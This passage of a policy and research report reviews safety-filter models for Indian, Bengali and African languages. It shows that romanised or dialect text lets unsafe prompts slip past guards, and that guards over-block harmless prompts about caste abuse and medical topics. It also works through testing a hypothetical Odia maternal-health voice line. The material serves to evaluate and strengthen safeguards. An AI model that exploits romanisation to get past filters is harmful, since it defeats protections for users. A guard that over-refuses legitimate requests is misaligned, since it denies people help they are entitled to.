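IndicGuard tried to cover regional harms directly. Its data came from the Nemotron safety collection, which CultureGuard created by adapting English safety data to other languages and cultures. IndicGuard took the collection's English examples of general harm and jailbreaks and its Hindi "culture-adaptive" examples, then translated everything with Google Translate to cover ten Indian languages. It used about 25,000 examples per language to train a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on two modest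 graphics cards.

Most of the text in the resulting regional dataset is translated. A culture-adaptive example in Malayalam started as Hindi text, so it can't cover a slur or a dispute that exists only in Kerala unless someone has already written about it in Hindi.

Bramhecha and colleagues compared their guard with the 8-billion-parameter CultureGuard. On users' messages, the F1 scores were:

| Language | IndicGuard | CultureGuard |
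|---|---|---|
| English | 89.1 | 86.0 |
| Hindi | 88.7 | 83.1 |
| Bengali | 87.8 | 82.5 |
| Tamil | 87.2 | 81.8 |
| Malayalam | 87.4 | 78.9 |

IndicGuard's test examples came from the same collection and translation software as its training examples, which gives it an advantage. Its lead over CultureGuard on assistants' replies is even less certain. For every language, CultureGuard's score on all replies is identical to its score without the jailbreak examples, which looks like a copying error. CultureGuard did well on jailbreaks, so its true overall scores are probably higher.

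IndicGuard also handled some languages it hadn't been trained on. On users' messages, it scored 83.9 in Nepali, 82.9 in Assamese, 80.6 in Maithili and 75.3 in Konkani. The test didn't include Odia, Santali or Bodo.

The benefit of the culture-adaptive data is unclear. When the developers added it to a guard trained on general harms, its F1 score on users' messages fell slightly in all 11 languages, for example from 86.1 to 85.7 in Marathi. The paper doesn't make clear whether the developers used exactly the same test for both versions, but these figures don't support its claim that each kind of data improved the guard.

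### The 0.00% over-refusal figure

Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard had an over-refusal rate of 0.00% on XSTest, and they take this as proof that the guard doesn't block legitimate messages. On the same test, they report an accuracy of 58.67% overall, 58.57% on harmful prompts and 100% on harmless prompts. The overall score can be this close to the score on harmful prompts only if almost every prompt counted as harmful. The over-refusal rate is therefore based on very few harmless prompts and is weak evidence for their claim.

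The percentages are consistent with a test of 450 prompts, with 449 counted as harmful and one as harmless. The guard flagged 263 of the 449 harmful prompts and let the harmless one through. The measured false alarm rate of zero is therefore based on a single prompt, and the true rate could be almost anything.

IndicGuard may have flagged many harmless prompts, since only 200 of the prompts in XSTest are harmful. If the researchers ran the standard set and their software misread the labels, at least 63 of the 263 flagged prompts were harmless, a false alarm rate of at least 25% on prompts of this kind. XSTest is also in English, so even a correct result wouldn't show how often IndicGuard blocks harmless questions in Punjabi. Checking the labels and rerunning the test, first in English and then in translation, would take little time.

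### A test in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters in ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers started with questions that 155 experts in six countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, had written to provoke bad answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an assistant. Two other models then wrote a pair of conversations, one where the assistant follows the rules and one where it breaks them. The researchers machine-translated the rules and conversations and discarded poor translations.

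Each guard had to decide whether the assistant had broken the rules. The F1 scores were:

| Guard or model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
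| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

CultureGuard scored about 20 points lower in the African languages than in English, and DeepSeek-3.1, a general model used as a guard, scored about 18 points lower. PolyGuard was the exception, but its English score was already low. Because about half of the conversations break the rules, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67. PolyGuard and CultureGuard did no better than that in the African languages.

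Some of the scores are low because the guard and the test use different rules. NeMoGuard and Llama Guard 3 each apply their own fixed list of harms, so they do badly even in English when the task is to enforce a different set of rules. The tests also differ in size and content between languages, with 2,449 conversations in English and only 39 in Nyanja, so the drop in scores outside English isn't due to language alone.

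Of the 15 models tested, 11 worked better with English rules than with translated ones when the conversation was in an African language. An Indian operator using a dynamic guard could therefore try keeping the rules in English and leaving users' messages untranslated. That is cheaper than translating every message, but nobody has tested it in Indian languages on this benchmark.

### Code-mixed and romanised messages

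All of the scores so far treat a language as if people wrote it in one way. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *BanglaShield*, tested guards on the same Bengali prompts in three forms: Bengali script, Bengali mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu, and Latin letters. The percentages of unsafe prompts that each guard labelled safe were:

| Guard | Bengali script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
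|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Mixing in foreign words made little difference, but romanising the text roughly doubled the misses for PolyGuard and IndicGuard. IndicGuard had scored 87.8 in Bengali on its developers' own test, which contained no romanised prompts like these.

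Without a guard, six assistants complied with an average of 35.8% of the harmful requests in Bengali script. IndicGuard cut this to 16.5%, but for romanised requests it cut the rate only from 34.0% to 22.6%. Asking each assistant to screen its own messages helped much less, lowering the rate by about five percentage points whatever form the requests were written in.

The researchers trained their own guard, BanglaShield, on all three forms. It has only 237 million parameters. A version trained only on Bengali script had an F1 of 87.2 on Bengali script and 39.4 on romanised text, while a version trained only on romanised text scored 80.2 on romanised text and 44.7 on Bengali script. The version trained on all three scored at least 84.4 on each. Developers of a Hindi guard should probably expect the same pattern and include messages like *Chuhe marne wali dawa kitni mix karni hai?* in the training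 data.

BanglaShield's miss rates are less impressive than they look because its harmless prompts are easy to spot. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 are product complaints that the researchers fitted into standard templates. A guard could learn to recognise the templates and treat most other text as unsafe. Software also produced the romanised and code-mixed prompts, and nobody checked them by hand, so they lack the varied spellings of real messages.

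Hassan and Hossain measured false alarms more directly. On 354 Bengali prompts in six forms of writing, including noisy spelling and regional dialect, they compared three guards:

| Guard | Recall | False alarm rate | Per 10,000 messages with 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B (Alibaba) | 55.2% | 13.3% | 55 caught, 1,317 false alarms |
| Nemotron guard 8B (Nvidia) | 41.7% | 35.6% | 42 caught, 3,524 false alarms |
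| BanglaVeilGuard | 88.5% | 20.0% | 88 or 89 caught, 1,980 false alarms |

The figures in the last column hold only if ordinary messages resemble the test prompts. Many of the harmless prompts touch on sensitive subjects, so a real service would probably have fewer false alarms.

The 20% figure also leaves out messages that BanglaVeilGuard held back because it was unsure. When the researchers used the guard to screen prompts for four assistants, between 39% and 44% of harmless prompts got no proper answer. People writing in dialect fared worst. With one assistant, 17 of 28 harmless dialect prompts got no proper answer, compared with a third of those in standard Bengali. The dialect prompts came from a collection built to study hate speech, so their subjects may explain part of the difference. But a guard that blocks unfamiliar text will tend to block messages from people whose way of writing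 was missing from its training data.

### Caste, religion and who defines harm

Safety filters have difficulty with caste insults and incitement between religious communities, which Indians call communal hatred, because the same words appear in abuse and in complaints about abuse. For example, a Dalit woman, from one of the castes long treated as untouchable, may need to quote an insult exactly when she asks for help writing a police complaint. A filter that blocks any request containing the word will block hers. If the filter doesn't recognize the word, or misses it when it is written in Latin letters, it will let through a request from someone who wants to send her the insult. Lowering the threshold for blocking catches more abuse but also blocks more complaints, and both kinds of error can harm the same community.

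Regional examples don't solve this if their labels are too broad. In IndicGuard's data, a Marathi request for help with an essay supporting British rule over India is labeled unsafe, under identity hate. Many Indians would find the essay offensive, but a history teacher could set it as an exercise. Hassan and Hossain's unsafe examples include a Bengali question about what protection the assistant has against people trying to extract its hidden instructions. A guard trained on such labels will block legitimate requests, and a test that uses the same labels will count those blocks as correct.

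Kabir and colleagues separate offensive content from requests for harmful help. Their offensive class includes prompts about caste discrimination and religious hatred, and they expect an assistant to give these a safe, useful answer. PolyGuard and IndicGuard blocked up to 63% of the prompts in this class. The miss rates above count the same prompts as "unsafe", and they make up 23% of the unsafe total. A guard that correctly let all of them through would therefore appear to miss 23% of unsafe prompts, even if it blocked every dangerous one.

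A label between safe and unsafe could help operators identify borderline messages. Bramhecha and colleagues write that ambiguous cases received the label "Needs Caution", and they warn that guards can suppress political debate, satire, scholarship and minority voices. But their finished guard can output only "safe" or "unsafe", so operators can't tell from the result that a message was borderline.

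The people who write a guard's list of harms make the most important choice about it, usually long before an Indian company installs it. CREST and IndicGuard support Indian languages in different ways, but both use categories from Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset. Abdullahi and colleagues argue for dynamic guards partly because such guards would let each region set its own rules. In their benchmark, however, GPT-5 wrote the rules, and native speakers checked samples of the translations in only four of the ten languages.

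Local control is also risky, because whoever writes the rules can define criticism as harm. A state government could configure a dynamic guard to block "content that disturbs communal harmony", and the guard might then block a journalist's questions about a riot as well as calls to join one. A foreign company's fixed list would be less likely to serve that government's interests but more likely to miss local abuse. If the people most often targeted by caste and religious abuse helped write the rules, and could appeal when a guard blocked them, operators would learn where the guard misses abuse and where it blocks legitimate speech.

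## What a deployer can show about safety in one language

The organisation that puts an assistant in front of the public has to decide whether it is safe enough to open. To justify that decision for one language, it needs evidence for four premises:

1. The model behaves acceptably in the language.
2. The safety filter works in it.
3. The tests predict what will happen in real use.
4. Someone who understands the language will notice failures.

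A hypothetical health charity in Odisha plans a voice line for pregnant women and new mothers, who can speak Odia or a mix of Hindi and English. Most callers ask about food, iron tablets or clinic dates. One in 20 mentions a danger sign such as heavy bleeding, and the line should tell her to go to hospital at once.

### How small losses add up

The line turns speech into text, translates the text into English and passes it to a language model. Suppose the speech recogniser keeps the danger sign in 92% of these calls, the translator keeps it in 96% of those, and the model responds correctly to 95% of what reaches it. The share of danger-sign calls that the line handles correctly is then:

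0.92 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.84

Of 1,000 women with a danger sign, the recogniser misses the sign for 80, the translator drops it for another 37, and the model mishandles 44 more. Each part works more than 90% of the time, but about one woman in six gets the wrong answer. Translating the reply back and reading it aloud would probably lead to a few more wrong answers.

The charity can also use the calculation to decide what to fix. A perfect recogniser would raise the total to 91%, compared with 88% for a perfect model.

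Multiplying the rates is valid only if the charity measured each step on the real output of the step before. If it has three separate error rates and doesn't know how the errors overlap, the share of calls with no errors could be anywhere from 83%, if no call has more than one error, to 92%, if the errors all fall on the same calls. The share could be even lower if the supplier tested the translator on clean text, because a garbled transcript is harder to translate.

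The charity can't get the 92% from word error rates. A caller might say *Subah se bleeding ho rahi hai* ("I've been bleeding since morning"), and the recogniser might write *feeding* for *bleeding*. One word in six is wrong, but the transcript describes a feeding baby. The charity has to run recordings of people describing danger signs through the recogniser and count how many of the signs appear in the transcripts, separately for Odia and for mixed Hindi-English.

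### Evidence about the model

The charity could get good evidence about the model by having Odia-speaking midwives script several hundred test calls, some with danger signs and some without, and having Odia-speaking clinicians grade the responses. It should set the pass mark before it sees the results. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If the line handles 84 of 100 danger-sign calls correctly, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 90%.

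The graders need to know medicine as well as the language. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says native fluency is necessary but not sufficient for judging high-risk answers. The brief is about weapons and hacking, but the point also applies to obstetrics.

The charity can't download such a test today. OpenAI's IndQA includes Odia and Hinglish but covers culture and reasoning, and IndicSafe's Odia prompts are about general harms. The closest published evidence is on Hindi and other languages. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, took 3,153 real WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal-health non-profit, in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. People labelled each message as an emergency, a routine question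 or too vague to tell, and the researchers asked eight models to do the same. Averaged over the four best models, the percentages for real emergencies were:

| Model's label for an emergency | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.1 | 66.8 | 65.4 |
| Too vague to tell | 15.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Routine | 16.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |

The models missed about a third of emergencies even in English, so a service that performs as well in Hindi as in English may still be unsafe. Some of the misses are debatable, because labellers had to treat doubtful cases as emergencies, and two people labelling the same messages agreed 87.5% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

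Khullar and colleagues estimate that romanised text could cause nearly 2 million extra errors at this one organisation, but this assumes that all 41 million people it has reached would use such a system. Most of the extra errors are also less dangerous than they sound. Models called 25.2% of routine questions too vague when they were written in Latin letters, compared with 12.8% in native script. But they recognised nearly as many emergencies in Latin letters as in native script, and were less likely to dismiss the romanised ones as routine.

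Two other resources may help with the Odia test. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, an evaluation suite that the Collective Intelligence Project and Microsoft developed with ASHA health workers. The ASHAs contributed their knowledge of the terms people use and how long they like answers to be. *The Big Picture* (The Asia Group, 2026) describes BODH, a platform launched in February for checking models against health data while protecting privacy. The charity would have to check whether either includes Odia speech about pregnancy.

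### Evidence about the filter

To show that the filter works, the charity needs the filter's recall and false alarm rate on Odia and mixed-language transcripts, with the recogniser's errors left in. It can't use IndicGuard's figures, because IndicGuard doesn't cover Odia. It could translate the text and run an English guard on it, but then it would have to test the translator and guard together.

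Even a good filter can miss dangerous errors in this service. If a woman says she is bleeding but the model recognizes the spoken word as *feeding* and tells her to rest and drink water, the filter lets the reply through because it contains nothing harmful. The filter is useful against other failures, such as a reply that gives doses for a dangerous home remedy.

A filter can also make the line worse. Callers have to talk about blood, sex, miscarriage and abortion, which a general-purpose filter may flag as suspicious. If it blocked 2% of correct replies to danger signs, the line would handle about 82% of these calls correctly, down from 84%. The charity should include ordinary questions on these subjects in the filter test.

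### From tests to real calls

A scripted call in a quiet office may go much better than a real one. Khullar and colleagues found that people wrote more than four in five Hindi messages in Latin letters, while most tests use native script. Real phone calls can differ from scripted ones in a similar way, because of accents, poor lines, crying babies and relatives who speak for the patient.

A safety test also has to cover the subjects its users ask about. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues point out that a health test translated from English may omit the questions Indians ask about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India than in much of the West.

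The best evidence would come from a pilot with consenting callers, in which a nurse listens to every call and can interrupt. If one caller in 20 has a danger sign, the charity needs about 2,000 calls to collect 100 with a danger sign. It could also record scripted calls about danger signs on cheap phones in villages, which would cost less but would still be acted speech.

The charity could also hire outside testers. *AI4Bharat, Josh Talks launch Voice of India AI evaluation platform*, in Business Standard, describes a service that opened in August 2026 and shares its name with the speech benchmark. It offers tests of single components, tests of the whole system under working conditions, and regular audits after launch. One of its first benchmarks is for banking. Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026) adds that the service covers safety and cultural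 appropriateness.

The voice line needs the whole-system test. AI4Bharat also makes speech recognisers, though the founders call the platform independent. A deployer choosing between an AI4Bharat recogniser and a competitor's should ask someone else to run the comparison.

### Noticing failures after launch

Suppose the charity's managers review calls by reading the English transcripts. They see a question about feeding and a sensible reply, so they mark the call as a success. Someone who understands the caller's language has to listen to the recording to catch the error.

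But listening to random calls is a slow way to find failures. If 5% of calls contain a danger sign and the line mishandles 16% of those, about 0.8% of all calls are serious failures. A reviewer who listens to 100 random calls has a 45% chance of hearing no serious failures, and would need to listen to about 1,250 to find ten.

A more efficient method is to phone a sample of callers a week after their calls and ask what happened to them. The charity could also ask local hospitals whether women admitted with complications had called the line first. Both methods find mistakes that don't show up in transcripts, but they require consent and careful handling of medical records.

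All this evidence no longer applies once a supplier replaces the model or the recogniser. The charity should keep its test recordings private, so that they don't end up in training data, and repeat the tests before accepting an update. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the charity can't maintain the argument, which is a good reason to prefer a fixed version or downloaded weights.

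### Choosing a design

The charity can also make the argument easier to support by changing the service. It has four main options, which it can combine:

| Design | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Translate into English and back | Delay and a fee on every call | The translation changes or drops a symptom |
| Answer directly in Odia | Native-speaking testers, and more tokens on some models | The model misunderstands Odia or knows less in it |
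| Limit the topics | Callers with other questions get no help | The line puts an emergency under a permitted topic |
| Pass calls to a person | Staff who speak the language, day and night | Nobody answers, or the software never passes the call on |

In the invented case, translating the Odia transcript into English and then giving it to the model succeeds 96% × 95% = 91.2% of the time. A model that works directly from the Odia transcript would be better if it responded correctly to more than 91.2% of danger signs. The charity can test this by giving both versions the same transcripts.

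Khullar and colleagues made a similar comparison, using GPT-4o for the translations. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each label is:

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
|---|---|---|
| Native script, unchanged | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Native script, translated into English | 77.9 | 75.1 |
| Latin letters, unchanged | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Latin letters, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Latin letters, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

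Translation made results slightly worse for messages in native script and better for romanised ones. Converting romanised text to native script helped more than translating it. For a voice line, this suggests having the speech recogniser output native script directly, though the study included neither speech nor Odia.

A model's overall score can rise even as it recognises fewer emergencies. In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite every message in clean native script and then reason step by step. Its F1 score on romanised messages rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but the share of emergencies it recognised fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. The researchers blame the rewriting, but they added the step-by-step reasoning at the same time, so it could equally be responsible. A deployer who chose the design with the higher F1 would have missed one more emergency in every eight.

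One solution was to recheck only the messages that GPT-4o had called too vague, which raised the share of emergencies it recognised to 69.3%. This leaves the emergencies it had already recognised unchanged, but it can't correct the model when it has dismissed an emergency as routine.

**Limited topics.** The charity could restrict the line to diet, supplements and appointments, using answers that Odia-speaking clinicians have approved, which would leave far fewer answers to test. But a woman who calls about iron tablets may mention her bleeding halfway through, so the system has to check for danger signs throughout every call. Listing those signs in the prompt seems to help. On a sample of 500 messages, Khullar and colleagues got the best results from a prompt that contained triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms and asked for a label straight away.

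**Passing calls to a person.** If a nurse received every case that the models labelled as an emergency or too vague, she would see about 85% of the romanised emergencies and 79% of those in native script, along with a third of the routine romanised messages. At the romanised error rates, a line with 1,000 calls a day would send her about 350 of them, or 29 hours of work at five minutes each. Supervisors in the ASHABot study worried about this kind of extra work even on a small service.

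The handover also needs a trigger that doesn't depend on the software understanding the caller. The line could open with a recorded question in Odia, "Are you bleeding, or do you have a fever or trouble breathing?", and connect anyone who presses 1 to a nurse. If 70% of women with a danger sign pressed 1, and the software handled the rest as before, about 95% of women with a danger sign would get the right response. This assumes that a nurse always answers, and that the women who don't press 1 are no harder for the software to understand than those who do. The charity could try the question on a few dozen callers before writing any software.

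### Duties and voluntary pledges

Indian AI policy offers the charity safety advice but does little to compel it to test in Odia. The IT ministry published its national framework, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), in November 2025. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a combination of new institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal" instruments, or safeguards built into the technology. At the launch, the government's scientific adviser summed up the guiding principle as "Do No Harm", according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). That principle covers harm in Odia, but it doesn't specify how many Odia calls the charity should test or what score is good enough.

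The government's press bureau, PIB, lists an AI Safety Institute among the institutions in the framework, alongside an AI Governance Group and an expert committee. The institute's creation doesn't by itself require anyone to submit a product to it. But the institute could, for example, keep secret test sets in each scheduled language, which deployers can't easily do alone. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a similar role for national institutes, which can bring together experts who are native speakers and provide secure computers.

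The main promise about languages comes from the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026) reports that 13 developers made the commitments. The Asia Group's list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Sarvam AI and BharatGen.

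One of the two commitments is to study how people use AI. The other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", is meant to ensure that systems work across languages and cultures, according to the ministry in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. Companies are to work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

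Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues call this commitment a clear but nonbinding requirement to evaluate models in many languages. The promise is looser as Construction World reports it, because a company could keep it by helping to build a Tamil dataset without ever publishing a safety score in Tamil. The Asia Group describes a deadline for only one of the commitments, which is to publish findings on usage by the next summit. It expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme.

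The commitments also apply to companies that make models. The charity has not signed them, and if it builds its line on BharatGen's Param2, which has had no safety training, the line will not be any safer because BharatGen signed them.

Follow-through since February has mostly been guidance and infrastructure. In its July brief, which cited the commitments, the Frontier Model Forum told developers to check judge models separately in each language and to report results by language instead of as one total. It also noted that AILuminate, a safety benchmark available in English, French and Chinese, is due to add Hindi and Tamil. The Voice of India platform opened in August, but its launch coverage doesn't link it to the commitments. None of this gives the charity a model maker's safety results in Odia.

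A contract is probably the quickest way to make the promise binding. If the state health department pays for the line, it can require Odia results before launch, audits afterwards and notice of model updates. The charity can ask the same of its suppliers. A maternal-health service may also have duties under medical, consumer and privacy law, which the charity's lawyers should check.

### Whether to require tests before release

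In *Can the bot really 'speak your language'?*, Bhatia and Vashistha (2026) argue that Indians should get equally good chatbots whatever language they speak. They want developers and deployers to have tests written natively in each language, and the government to encourage the use of these tests. They concede that evaluations are expensive and slow. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues add that outsiders should run tests independently of the companies, and that the companies should publish detailed results and stop threatening good-faith researchers with legal action.

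A rule that required tests in every language before release would go further than either article. It would protect people who can't check an answer elsewhere and stop companies from using Odia speakers to discover faults they had already fixed in English.

Opponents of such rules worry that safety requirements keep useful technology from people who need it. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026) describes how the focus of the AI summits moved from the dangers of advanced models in 2023 to adoption and development in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", MeriTalk reports. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said at the summit that rules for particular sectors and uses best allow adoption. He was talking about regulation in general, not language tests, but the concern applies to them too, because a woman in a remote village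 has nobody to call while the charity is still testing.

A simple model shows when that argument works. Suppose half of women with a danger sign would go to hospital without the line, and that all callers go if they get a correct answer and stay home if they get a wrong one. Of 1,000 such women, 839 get a correct answer, and about 420 of them would otherwise have stayed home. The other 161 get a wrong answer, and about 80 of them would otherwise have gone. The line helps more women than it harms, as it would whenever its success rate was higher than the share who would have gone anyway.

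So an imperfect line can be much better than none. But the charity can't use this argument unless it knows the success rate in Odia, which requires a test. The comparison also treats failing the 80 women as acceptable because the line helps the 420, and many doctors would reject that if a few weeks of work could save most of the 80.

The amount of testing could depend on the risk. The Frontier Model Forum proposes tiers, with full tests in high-priority languages, basic tests in others and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. That is practical for a company that supports 100 languages, but a low-resource language may need more checking than Hindi because less of the English safety training carries over to it. For the voice line, a better compromise is to open in stages. The charity could start in two districts with nurses listening to every call, and let the software answer alone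 only on topics where it has passed testing.

A rule that covered only the languages a company advertises could also backfire, because the company could stop advertising Odia while its model still answered in it. Attaching the duty to risky uses, such as advice in medical emergencies, would avoid this and fit Kratsios's preference for rules by sector. The charity would then have to test its line in Odia, whatever languages the model's maker claimed to support.
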